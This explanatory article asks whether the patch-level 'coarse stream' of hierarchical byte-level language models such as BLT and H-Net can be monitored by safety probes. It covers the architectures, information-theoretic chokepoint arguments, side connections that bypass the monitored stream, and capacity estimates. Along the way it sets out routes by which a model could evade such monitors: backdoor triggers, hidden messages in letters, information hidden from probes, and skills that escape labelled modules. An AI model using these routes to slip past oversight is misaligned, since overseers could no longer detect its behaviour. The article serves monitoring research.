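# Is the coarse stream of a hierarchical language model a bottleneck that can be monitored?

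## What is a hierarchical language model, and what is its coarse stream?

A hierarchical language model is a neural network that processes text at two resolutions. It shares most of its parts with ordinary language models. Small modules at the input and output handle every byte or token, while a much larger network between them processes a shorter sequence of vectors, each of which represents several consecutive bytes or tokens. This shorter sequence is called the coarse stream. Because most of the model's computation happens there, it may be a good place for a safety monitor, which is a separate system that reads a model's text or internal vectors and flags signs of unwanted behaviour.

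### The parts of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. To write text, a program picks one symbol according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. No part of the computation behind a prediction may depend on the symbol being predicted or on any later symbol.

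The symbol can be a byte or a token. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the common UTF-8 encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, and characters in many other scripts take two or more. A token is a longer unit, usually a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 30,000 to 300,000 entries (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Bolmo*). Tokens shorten the sequence because each usually covers several bytes, with an average of 4.4 for Llama 3, a model family from Meta. But the network receives each token as a single item, without its spelling. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained two models of similar size on the same data, one on Llama 3's tokens and one on bytes. On a spelling test, the token model got 1.1% right and the byte model got 99.9%.

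The network turns each symbol into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers, and a stack of layers rewrites these vectors. In a Transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has two steps. Attention first collects information for each position from earlier positions, by scoring how relevant each one is and taking a weighted average of what they hold. A feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. A residual connection around each step adds the step's result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so earlier information stays available to later layers.

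Attention keeps an entry for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text. State-space layers, the best known of which is Mamba, instead keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each symbol. Some hierarchical models use them in their small modules because they take little compute on long byte sequences.

### One sentence through a hierarchical model

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) divides its model into four components: a local encoder, a boundary predictor that divides the bytes into groups, a global model, and a local decoder. The paper notes that other recent designs are similar.

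The sentence "The cat sat." has twelve bytes, counting the two spaces and the full stop. Suppose the boundary rule is the simplest possible, a cut after every fourth byte, as in LOCAL64, a small model from *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026).

The model first looks up a vector for each byte in a table of 256 rows. The local encoder, a network of one or a few layers, turns the twelve vectors into twelve fine-level states, in most designs mixing in some information from neighbouring bytes. Then comes the grouping. The bytes fall into three patches, "The ", "cat " and "sat.", and the model condenses the fine-level states of each patch into one patch vector. Twelve positions have become three. (The literature on one of the main designs, H-Net, calls a patch a chunk.)

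The global model takes the three patch vectors as input. It is usually an ordinary Transformer, except that its attention runs between patches. The coarse stream consists of these vectors as they enter the global model, pass through its layers and leave it.

The model now has to return the results to the byte positions without using future symbols to make predictions. The patch vector for "sat." already contains the letters s, a and t, so a decoder that used it to predict those letters would be copying the answer. LOCAL64 avoids this by shifting the outputs one patch later. It copies the output computed from "The " and "cat " to each of the four byte positions of "sat.", and it gives the first patch a vector of zeros because nothing comes before it.

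The local decoder combines the copied vector with byte-level information and produces the probabilities for the next byte. When the model is generating text, the program picks "s", feeds it back in, obtains probabilities for "a", and so on. The copied vector stays the same through all four steps, and the global model runs again only when the full stop completes the patch. In many designs the decoder also receives the fine-level states through a skip path that bypasses the global model.

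The global model needs a decoder because it cannot predict a whole patch at once, as *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) explains. A patch of four bytes has 256⁴ possible values, more than four billion, and a model cannot assign a separate probability to each. Predicting the bytes independently does not work either. If the text could continue equally well with "cat" or "dog", an independent predictor would also give weight to "cag" and "dot". A decoder avoids this by predicting each byte from the bytes already written in the patch. The design therefore requires some byte-level computation outside the global model, and anyone monitoring the coarse stream has to account for it.

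### Why the large network runs once per patch

The design is meant to save computation. Yu and colleagues observe that most bytes are easy to predict, such as the last letters of a word whose beginning is already known, and that a large network is wasted on them. They estimate that processing a text of T bytes takes about 2T(G/P + L) arithmetic operations, where G is the number of parameters in the global model, L is the number in the local model and P is the patch length. The global model can therefore be P times larger than a model that runs on every byte, for roughly the same amount of computation, provided that the local model stays small.

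Patches also reduce the computation needed for attention. In an ordinary Transformer, this computation grows with T². With patches it grows with T²/P² + TP, and a suitable patch length reduces this to T^(4/3). The saving is small for large models, because attention between positions accounts for only 1.4% of the operations in an architecture like GPT-3's. Feedforward networks account for most of the operations, and the division by P applies to them too.

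Generation is also faster, because layers have to run one after another and the global model's many layers run only once per patch instead of once per symbol. A MegaByte model with 1.5 billion parameters generated sequences 40% faster than a standard Transformer with 350 million parameters.

### From Hourglass to H-Net

Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues (2021) brought the pattern of shortening, processing and expanding to text generation with Hourglass, the model in *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models*. They took the idea from U-Net, an image network that shrinks its input and enlarges it again, and adapted it to next-symbol prediction. After shortening by a factor of k, one vector helps to predict k symbols, so they first shift the sequence by a further k − 1 positions to keep the vector from containing symbols it helps to predict. They also showed that a version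 without full-resolution layers would generate the symbols of a group independently, the fault in the cat-and-dog example. On enwik8, a benchmark made of the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia, they ran four layers at full length, eight at a third of the length and four more at full length. This model reached 0.98 bits per byte, a measure of prediction loss in which lower is better, with 146 million parameters. Transformer-XL, the architecture they built on, reached 0.99 with 277 million.

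MegaByte followed in 2023 and moved still more of the capacity into the global model. In its basic form it has no local encoder. It concatenates the embeddings of a patch's bytes, which loses no information, and passes the resulting long vector to the global model. A small local model then starts afresh in each patch, taking the global model's output and the previous byte as inputs. Among the configurations for which Yu and colleagues estimated compute, the smallest has a local model of 151 million parameters and a global model of 452 million, and the largest has 3.2 billion and 170 billion. The local model's share of the parameters therefore falls from a quarter to under 2%. The weak point was the fixed patch length, because the same word can be split into patches differently depending on where it starts. When Pagnoni and colleagues later compared MegaByte with token models at equal compute,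 it performed worse.

Two designs from 2024 made the cuts depend on the text. SpaceByte, by Kevin Slagle, starts a new patch after each space or similar byte, so that patches roughly follow words, and adds a local encoder. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues developed at Meta, starts a new patch where the next byte is hard for a separate small language model to predict. In their example, the answer to who composed *The Magic Flute* is "Mozart", whose first letter is hard to predict but whose remaining letters are easy once the "M" is known. BLT uses attention to move information between bytes and patches. Each patch vector first collects information from its own bytes, and the byte positions later collect information from patch vectors. With 8 billion parameters, BLT averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding, compared with 60.0% for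 a model that used Llama 3's tokens and the same training compute. Earlier hierarchical models had shown promise only at much smaller sizes.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net in July 2025. The paper has since been revised, and the figures here are from the first version. H-Net learns its patch boundaries jointly with the rest of the model, so it needs neither a rule about spaces nor a second language model. Its encoder and decoder consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers. It forms each patch vector from the fine-level state at the patch's first byte and leaves the other states out of the global model's input. During generation, each new byte passes through the encoder, and the boundary predictor determines whether the global model runs. The decoder then uses the global model's new output if it ran, or an earlier output if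 it didn't. The global model can itself be an H-Net, which adds a second, coarser stream inside the first. With data and compute held equal, the one-level version matched a token-based Transformer at more than a billion parameters, and the two-level version overtook it after 30 billion bytes of training.

### What followed

All these models were trained from scratch, which is expensive for a competitive language model. Minixhofer and colleagues instead built Bolmo, released in December 2025, from Olmo 3 7B, an open token-based model. They kept its Transformer as the global model and added a new one-layer encoder and four-layer decoder. The new layers are mLSTMs, which, like Mamba, carry a memory of fixed size. The conversion took 39.3 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of a typical budget for a model of this kind. Pagnoni and colleagues had already tried something similar with Llama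 3.1, but with a larger loss of performance. If such conversions become routine, a developer could turn an ordinary model into a hierarchical one without repeating the original training.

A second line of work applies the same compression to tokens. Dynamic Large Concept Models (DLCM) merge runs of consecutive tokens into vectors called concepts, and process those. In this field a concept is a patch made of tokens, and the name is not evidence that a person could interpret the vector. *ConceptMoE* (2026) merges neighbouring tokens that are similar in meaning, and combines this with a mixture of experts, a type of layer that activates only some of its subnetworks for each input. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that can compress by a factor of two, four or eight and can change the factor between turns of a conversation. On a multi-turn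 coding task, it was 5.87 percentage points more accurate than a conventional mixture-of-experts model and used 41.1% less compute.

*When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) describes the principle that BLT and its successors share, which is to put more compute where prediction is hard. One successor, Scratchpad Patching, runs the global model additional times at uncertain bytes, and another, SOMBRERO, trains learned boundary predictors to place boundaries at surprising bytes. *TurboMamba* (2026) instead runs the global model less often and strengthens the local path, which takes less compute, partly with a memory for lexical information. This complicates monitoring the coarse stream, because it moves part of the predictive work out of that stream.

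It is also unclear how much the hierarchy contributes beyond speed. In the English-only experiments of *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), models that ran every layer on every byte outperformed all the hierarchical models tested. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse, but they held compute per byte equal, which left their byte-by-byte models with about 200 million parameters against H-Net's 680 million. The two results are consistent if hierarchy helps mainly by allowing a larger network for the same compute. For users who need the speed and memory savings of hierarchy, *Toppling the Hierarchy* recommends alternating between character-level and word-level layers. Such a model would have several short coarse stretches separated by fine-level computation, so there would be no single global model to monitor.

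### Sizes of two reference models

BLT and H-Net are the designs with the most complete published descriptions, and two of their configurations serve as worked examples from here on.

| Model | Local encoder | Global model | Local decoder | Average patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 8B | 1 Transformer layer, width 1,280, 20M parameters | 32 Transformer layers, width 4,096, 6.4B parameters | 6 Transformer layers, width 1,280, 120M parameters | about 4.5 bytes |
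| H-Net, one level, Large (680M parameters in all) | 4 Mamba-2 layers, width 1,024 | 22 Transformer layers, width 1,536 | 4 Mamba-2 layers, width 1,024 | 4.8 bytes |

Width is the number of entries in each vector. H-Net's fine-level states have 1,024 entries, while its global model uses vectors with 1,536, so H-Net appends the same 512 learned numbers to every patch vector. Only the first 1,024 entries therefore depend on the text when a vector enters the global model. H-Net keeps the first 1,024 entries of each output vector and drops the rest.

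The BLT counts cover only layers, so they leave out the large tables of learned vectors in which the encoder looks up sequences of three to eight bytes. A single table with 500,000 entries of width 1,280 would hold 640 million numbers, compared with 20 million in the encoder's one layer. The patch length of 4.5 bytes is an average over the training data. For the benchmark tests, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the uncertainty threshold for starting a new patch, which shortened the patches and made the global model run more often.

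In the compute formula of Yu and colleagues, the global model's 6.4 billion parameters come to 1.42 billion per byte, because it runs once per patch of 4.5 bytes. The two local modules add 0.14 billion. They hold about 2% of the parameters in the layers but account for about 9% of the compute, because they run on every byte. This estimate ignores attention between positions and the layers that move information between the two resolutions. Running all the layers on every byte would take about four times as much compute. At this patch length, BLT saves almost no compute compared with a token model, since Llama 3's tokens are about as long as BLT's patches. With patches of eight bytes, Pagnoni and colleagues put the saving at nearly half of the compute for generation.

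### Use in deployed models

As far as public sources show, no widely used model has such a design. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that byte-level models had not seen widespread adoption and that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. Their statement does not rule out that a leading model uses a token-to-concept design, because such models also take subword tokens as input and would look like any other token model to a user. Several of the researchers behind *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* work or worked at ByteDance, which has large AI products, but the paper presents experiments and mentions no product that uses the method.

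## Why would the coarse stream be a good place to monitor a model?

A monitor that uses a model's internal vectors usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from them, such as whether the model is writing malicious code. Researchers have to choose which vectors to give the probe. The coarse stream is the obvious choice in a hierarchical model, whereas an ordinary Transformer has a vector for every token at every layer and no layer that stands out.

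The coarse stream is convenient to monitor because an engineer has to instrument only one module. In BLT 8B, a probe could read vectors as they enter or leave the 32-layer global model and ignore the encoder and decoder. It would also have fewer positions to read, since a 9,000-byte text has 9,000 fine-level states per layer but only about 2,000 patch vectors at BLT's average patch length. There is little reduction compared with a token-based model, though, because patches are about as long as tokens.

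Patches can also be closer to words than tokens are, if the boundary rule follows the spaces. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, reports that the splitting rule in its word-based model averages more than five bytes per word, compared with around four per token for a typical tokenizer. When a probe flags such a patch, a reviewer can look up the word it covers. But the reviewer can't tell from the word what the vector contains, because the global model mixes in information from earlier patches. The vector for "cat " may hold a good deal about the rest of the text.

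### The argument in four premises

Monitoring the coarse stream, however convenient, would be of little use if a model could misbehave without leaving a trace there. The strongest case for monitoring it rests on four premises.

1. Everything relevant to the unwanted behaviour crosses the coarse stream. Spelling may stay in the local modules, but planning or deception needs the large network. A model that produced the behaviour using only information that travelled through byte-level connections would break this premise.
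2. The coarse stream holds little enough for a monitor to inspect. A measurement would break this premise if it showed that patch vectors carry much more than the monitor examines, and that the decoder uses the surplus.
3. A monitor can read what the coarse stream holds. This premise would fail if the coarse stream determined the behaviour but probes trained on labelled examples did no better than chance.
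4. The contents stay readable when training puts pressure on them. The finding to look for here is a model that keeps the behaviour after further training while the probe stops working.

If one premise fails, the monitor may still catch many cases, but the absence of an alarm is no longer good evidence that nothing is wrong.

The first premise is plausible because BLT 8B's global model has about fifty times as many parameters in its layers as the decoder. But there is evidence that it does not hold for every task. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* separated the contributions of attention and feedforward layers and found that attention between bytes is the main mechanism behind character manipulation. Rearranging letters is harmless in itself, but a model would use the same skill to hide a message in the letters of a text.

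The encouraging evidence on readability comes from models that reason in continuous vectors instead of written text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) matched such vectors to the most similar words in the model's vocabulary and often recovered the expected reasoning steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used hints to test whether a monitor could detect when a model had relied on one. This was detectable from the model's internal states whether or not the model wrote its reasoning down. Patch vectors are also continuous and unlabelled, so these results give some hope that they can be read too, but neither result comes from the coarse stream of a hierarchical model.

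The fourth premise looks weaker. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tracked an internal signal of decision quality through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. The signal formed early in both the 16-layer and 24-layer configurations. The 16-layer model kept it, but ordinary training for prediction was enough to remove it from the 24-layer model, even as that model's predictions improved. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B also differ in how well such a signal survives, despite having the same number of layers and the same width. A published architecture is therefore not enough to infer that its coarse stream will be readable. Deliberate pressure on the signal is a further problem. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* leaves open whether its own signal would survive reinforcement learning, and cites attacks that hide information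 from probes.

### What counts as a chokepoint

The first premise is about routes through the model, which a graph can describe exactly. The graph has a node for every vector in the model, and an arrow from one vector to another wherever the model computes the second directly from the first. A chokepoint between an input and an output is a set of nodes that every path from the input to the output passes through. Graph theorists call such a set a cut, because removing it leaves no path.

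Whether the coarse stream is a chokepoint depends on which input and output one picks. For example, a MegaByte model with four-byte patches splits "The cat sat." into "The ", "cat " and "sat.", and its local model starts afresh in each patch. The patch "cat " can influence the prediction of the "a" in "sat." only through the vector that the global model supplies for the last patch, so that vector is a chokepoint between the two. It is not a chokepoint between the "s" and the "a", because the local model reads the "s" directly.

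The probe's position in the global model also matters. Attention can fetch information from an earlier patch at any layer, so a probe that reads only the newest patch at layer 10 can miss something that layer 20 collects from the first patch. To cover every path through the global model at a given layer, a monitor has to read the vectors of all patches at that layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar graph. They mark some nodes as interpretable, such as the text a model writes while reasoning, and measure the longest computation that avoids those nodes. To decide whether a node counts as interpretable, they suggest checking whether its contents are enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Alternatively, they suggest asking whether training optimized the node to imitate human writing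 or to look good to people. Training shapes patch vectors only by how useful they are to later layers, so the case for marking them as interpretable would have to rest on experiments.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a node as interpretable only if its outputs are text or other human-understandable media learned in pre-training. It excludes continuous states that gradients pass through during training. Patch vectors are such states, so the coarse stream would not count as interpretable by this standard even if it were a perfect bottleneck.

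### How one side connection removes the guarantee

A chokepoint is valuable because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the input text, M the coarse stream and Y the output. If Y depends on X only through M, a chain that information theorists write as X → M → Y, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y, or Y about X. No later processing can recover information about the input that M has lost. The same holds for any single feature of the input, such as whether it contains a harmful request, so M must contain at least as much information about that feature as the output does.

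Now suppose that X consists of two independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true: whether the text is about finance, and whether it contains a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. M keeps only the first fact, so I(X; M) is one bit. In the chain, Y can contain no information about the trigger, so the model cannot respond to it. If we add an arrow from X directly to Y, the output can reflect both facts, and I(X; Y) can reach two bits while I(X; M) is still one. The theorem no longer applies, because Y no longer depends on X only through M. A monitor on M could not detect the trigger even when the output was responding to it.

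*Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) made this point about U-Nets, the image networks that inspired Hourglass. Skip connections carry data past the narrow middle of a U-Net, and experiments on small U-Nets confirmed that some of the expected inequalities fail. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) describes H-Net as "U-Net-like", and the skip paths in hierarchical language models raise the same problem.

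Including the side connection in the cut restores the guarantee. If S is what the side connection carries, then M and S together form a chokepoint, and the inequality holds for the pair. But a monitor that reads both has to process fine-level states, so it loses the advantage of reading fewer positions.

Even an intact chain guarantees only that the information is present. The inequality does not account for how hard that information is to decode. For example, an encrypted message contains as many bits as the plain text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) addresses both broken chains and the difficulty of decoding in models that reason in text. Its graph lets the prompt influence the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning, and it separately analyses how far a practical monitor of limited capacity falls short of an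 ideal one.

Whether a side connection does harm depends on how much the model uses it. The closest measurements come from concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict concepts a person can understand, such as whiskers and a tail, and then use those concepts to predict the answer, such as "cat". Many newer versions add a side channel to improve accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) replaced the side channel's content with a value unrelated to the input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. Penalizing that reliance during training reduced it substantially.

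Debot and Marra also explain why a model may use a side channel even when the concepts contain everything it needs. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear final layer cannot compute that rule from the two concepts, so training can favor computing the result elsewhere and sending it through the side channel. The coarse stream could therefore contain enough information for a task without the model relying on it.

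### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The word "bottleneck" can mean that the coarse stream has fewer positions than the text, that most of the computation happens there, or that only a limited amount of information can get through. In hierarchical models, the coarse stream has fewer positions, and most of the computation happens there. In BLT 8B, it accounts for about 91% of the layers' computation.

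Neither fact implies a limit on information, so a claim that the coarse stream has one needs separate evidence. MegaByte's patch vectors, for instance, lose no information. A continuous vector can also hold much more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates about 15 bits for a token and about 40,960 for a vector of 2,560 numbers.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) shows that the name "concept bottleneck model" can be misleading, because standard training requires each component to predict its assigned concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement. The paper proposes an added training penalty that removes whatever the concept does not explain. Similarly, a probe on the coarse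 stream may read one property with high accuracy from a vector that also carries many others. Researchers call this extra information "leakage", and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) names bypasses and side channels as one source of it.

A real limit on information would help but would not be enough. Sheffield and colleagues consider a rule that counts a model as interpretable at any point where it outputs only a few bits. The rule would admit models that reason in a small set of invented symbols with no human meaning. They also mention a theoretical argument that a tighter channel could lead a model to pack hidden content into each symbol, though they are unsure how much weight to give it.

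### Who has made the argument

Few publications explicitly argue for monitoring the coarse stream of a hierarchical language model. Hwang and colleagues list better interpretability among H-Net's advantages, but attribute it to avoiding tokenization. The bottleneck argument is much better established for written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that a model has to compress its reasoning from large internal vectors into single tokens, which are far easier to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) add in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people may not be able to understand this text even if the model needs to use it.

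The nearest version for internal vectors is in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. The paper describes a language model with no direct path from its last internal vector to its prediction. The model instead expresses that vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors and predicts from the sum, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". In the company's own tests, this reduced accuracy only slightly on five standard benchmarks, and concept detection did not become less reliable as the models grew.

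The design closes the side route at the output, as premise 1 requires, so all the information goes through the concept layer. However, only some of the concepts in that layer have labels. The rest, typically a much larger set, are "unknown" concepts that training pushes to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out, so part of the information passes through the layer unlabelled.

### Designing models for monitoring

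Other researchers argue that developers should consider monitoring when they choose an architecture. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report how much computation a model can perform between readable steps, which they can calculate before training. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* suggests reserving some of a model's internal vectors for monitoring and training them directly for that purpose.

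Watts and Sokol (2026) make the broadest case in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*. They start from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can do complex tasks with much less written reasoning than its predecessors. They argue that monitoring needs a signal that the model cannot easily control and that is cheap to read, since having another language model read the reasoning can add 20% to the cost of running a system. They think probes struggle with situations unlike their training examples. They also find that architecture has received far less investment than other approaches, so moderate spending on it could bring large returns.

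Watts and Sokol propose an extension of the mixture of experts, not a hierarchy of bytes and patches. A general module would pass each token to one or more specialist modules, and a final module would process the results. During training, labels on the data would steer dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking into designated modules. Labels would also steer skills such as deception, long-term planning and evading detection into designated experts, which are smaller subnetworks within single layers. The monitor would read only the routing, meaning which labelled modules and experts handle each token. Watts and Sokol regard strategic reasoning combined with a dangerous subject as the most important warning sign. A developer could respond by disabling the module or restricting the model's access to tools.

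Reading a labelled choice is much easier than decoding a patch vector, as long as the labels stay accurate. But the model might bypass the labelled module, just as it might bypass the coarse stream. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that a dangerous skill may also end up in the shared parts of the network, where the model could use it without activating the labelled module. They point to earlier methods that confined knowledge to chosen parts of small models.

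The design is untested. Watts and Sokol propose five experiments but have run none of them. One would penalize a model for using a labelled expert, then check whether the expert's skill deteriorates or moves elsewhere in the network. They expect it to deteriorate. If it moved, the model could still use the skill without the monitor detecting it.

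## How much information can the coarse stream carry, and how much does it carry?

The second premise of the case for monitoring is that the coarse stream carries little enough information for a monitor to inspect. Capacity and throughput are both relevant to this premise. Capacity is the most information a patch vector could hold, which follows from a model's published dimensions. Throughput is the amount of information in that vector that later computation uses, and measuring it requires experiments.

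### Capacity on paper

A patch vector in BLT 8B has 4,096 numbers. Pagnoni and colleagues do not state their precision, but at 16 bits each, which is usual for language models, a vector has 65,536 bits. The average patch is 4.5 bytes, or 36 bits, of text. In principle, a vector can therefore hold about 1,800 times as many bits as the patch it represents.

Comparing widths avoids the assumption about precision. BLT's encoder keeps 1,280 numbers for every byte, or 5,760 for an average patch, and the patch vector has 71% as many. So although the coarse stream is much shorter than the byte sequence, it still holds 910 numbers per byte of text. For patches of three bytes or fewer, the patch vector has more numbers than all the fine-level states it summarizes combined.

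H-Net narrows the stream more. In its Large model, only 1,024 of the numbers in each incoming patch vector depend on the text. At 16 bits each, they can hold 16,384 bits, while an average patch of 4.8 bytes contains 38.4 bits of text. H-Net keeps only one fine-level state per patch, so the stream has about 213 text-dependent numbers per byte, compared with 1,024 in the encoder.

| | BLT 8B | H-Net Large |
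|---|---|---|
| Text in an average patch | 36 bits | 38.4 bits |
| Text-dependent numbers in an incoming patch vector | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Capacity at 16 bits per number | 65,536 bits | 16,384 bits |
| Capacity divided by text in the patch | 1,820 | 427 |
| Numbers per byte in the encoder | 1,280 | 1,024 |
| Numbers per byte in the coarse stream | 910 | 213 |

All of this is arithmetic on published dimensions, not measurement.

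In H-Net, each patch vector comes from the encoder's state at the patch's first byte, so it contains at most that byte and whatever the encoder has retained from earlier text. The rest of the patch can reach the global model only with the next vector. If a probe raises an alarm on one vector, the cause may therefore be text in the previous patch.

Inside the global model, the 512 appended positions can fill with text-dependent content as the layers rewrite the vector, which raises the capacity to 24,576 bits. H-Net drops those positions at the exit, so a probe that reads all 1,536 numbers just before then could respond to content that the decoder never receives.

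### Why usable capacity is lower

A network cannot use all of those bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, eight bits set a number's order of magnitude, from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. The numbers inside a network occupy a small part of that range, so most settings of those eight bits never occur. The entries of a vector also tend to vary together, so they partly repeat the same information. Later layers mostly respond smoothly to their input, so two vectors that differ only in the last binary digit of one entry will usually produce almost identical outputs, and the difference carries no useful information.

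One way to allow for this last limit is to treat small differences as if noise had drowned them. Suppose that each of d entries carries a signal of power S, and that independent Gaussian noise of power N is added to it. Claude Shannon's formula then gives the capacity in bits:

C = (d/2) log₂(1 + S/N).

With noise as strong as the signal, BLT's 4,096-entry vector could still carry 2,048 bits, or 57 times the 36 bits of text in an average patch. To reduce the capacity to 36 bits, the noise would need about 80 times the signal's power. The nominal figure could therefore be far too high, and the vector would still not be a narrow channel.

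### How much the text can supply

A patch vector also cannot contain more information about the text than the text so far contains, because the layers of these models are deterministic.

A patch brings much less new information than its raw number of bits, because most bytes are partly predictable from what precedes them. A model's loss in bits per byte estimates how much new information each byte adds. At a loss of 0.755 bits per byte, a patch of 4.8 bytes in H-Net Large brings about 3.6 bits. Even at one bit per byte, it would bring only 4.8. These estimates are, if anything, too high, because an imperfect model predicts the text less well than an ideal one would.

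But new information accumulates, and a patch vector may carry content from any earlier patch. BLT 8B trained on contexts that averaged 16,000 bytes. Such a context contains roughly 13,600 bits of information, about a fifth of one patch vector's nominal capacity. This assumes about 0.85 bits per byte, close to the loss that Pagnoni and colleagues report for BLT models with a billion parameters. Even with noise as strong as the signal, a vector could hold about 2,400 bytes of text if the text were perfectly compressed. A model is unlikely to compress its context that well, but the vector's width doesn't rule it out.

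A monitor would use only a small part of the coarse stream's nominal capacity. If it checked a thousand yes-or-no properties, it would extract at most 1,000 bits per vector, or 1.5% of that capacity in BLT 8B.

Counting bits can also miss a plan that the model works out from its prompt. The prompt and the model's weights determine the plan, so it adds no information in Shannon's sense, even though it may be the most important thing in the vector. A low throughput would therefore limit how much text the model could secretly send through the coarse stream, but it would not show that the stream contained no plan.

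### Ways to measure throughput

A direct experiment is to train a separate network to reconstruct the bytes of a patch from its vector. If the network still needs L bits on average to specify the bytes after it has read the vector, then

I(X; M) ≥ H(X) − L,

where X is the text of the patch, M is the vector and H(X) is the entropy of the text, the average number of bits needed to specify it without the vector. For example, four random lowercase letters have an entropy of 18.8 bits. If the network recovers them with 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, the vector contains at least 16.8 bits about them.

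This is a lower bound, because a better network might recover more. It applies to the information in the vector, some of which the model's own decoder may ignore. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text. An experimenter can estimate H(X) with a language model, but the estimate will be somewhat too high, so the result is no longer a strict bound. Random letters have a known entropy, but a model may encode them differently from the text it was trained on.

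Degrading the vectors gives an upper bound on the throughput the model needs. An experimenter rounds each number to fewer bits, or adds noise, and measures the change in loss. If the loss of BLT 8B on a text stayed the same with 4 bits per number, then 16,384 bits per vector would be enough for the model to predict that text equally well. The model may need fewer bits than this, because the rounded numbers can still carry redundant information. Shannon's formula gives a similar bound for added noise. Switching the stream off is the extreme case of this test. A developer could also train a model on coarsely rounded vectors from the start, which would build the limit into the architecture.

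A rise in the loss is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the missing bits or may just not have been trained on rounded vectors. A flat loss can also mislead. If a model misbehaves in one text out of a million, rounding can destroy the signal behind that behaviour and hardly change the average loss. The bound then holds for ordinary text, but the model may still use the discarded bits in the rare case that a monitor is meant to catch.

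Effective rank takes less computation, since it requires only a collection of vectors. It estimates the number of directions in which they vary. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Vectors that vary equally in 300 directions and not at all in the others have an effective rank of 300, whatever their width.

Effective rank is neither an upper nor a lower bound on throughput, although a low value would suggest that the vectors are highly redundant. The position along a single direction can carry many bits, so the number of directions does not determine the number of bits. Effective rank also gives little weight to directions with little variance. A yes-or-no flag along a direction with 0.01% of the variance would hardly change the effective rank, but a decoder could still read it without error if nothing else varied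 along that direction.

Mutual-information estimators approximate I(X; M) from samples. The simplest ones divide each dimension into bins and count how many vectors fall into each cell. With only two bins per dimension, a vector of 4,096 numbers has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible cells. Almost every sample then lands in its own cell, and the estimated entropy cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples. Estimates of how much the vectors reveal about a particular label can instead be too high, because with few samples per label, vectors that share a label look more alike than they are.

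Contrastive estimators train a network to identify which of N candidate texts belongs to a given vector. They give a lower bound on the information the vector carries about its text, but that bound cannot exceed log₂ N bits. With 65,536 candidates, the bound is at most 16 bits.

Mutual information is also of limited use as a measure. If no two texts produce exactly the same vector, the vector determines the text, and the mutual information between them equals the full entropy of the text, even if no practical decoder could recover any of it. A binned estimate is lower only because the bins merge different vectors, so it depends on bin size as well as on the network.

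### How the decoder reads the vector

An experiment by Pagnoni and colleagues suggests that throughput depends on the decoder as well as on the vector. They trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter BLT model on 100 billion bytes, varying which decoder layers attend to the patch vectors. The loss on text like the training data was 0.861 bits per byte when only the first layer did so and 0.846 when every layer did. The difference is about 0.07 bits for a patch of 4.5 bytes.

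The patch vectors had the same width in both versions, so their capacity cannot explain the improvement. The decoder probably extracted more from them because it had repeated access, but the extra attention layers also added computation, and separate training may have changed the vectors. The difference in loss reflects only information that helped predict the next bytes, so it does not bound how much other information the vectors contained.

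### Soft entropy in token models

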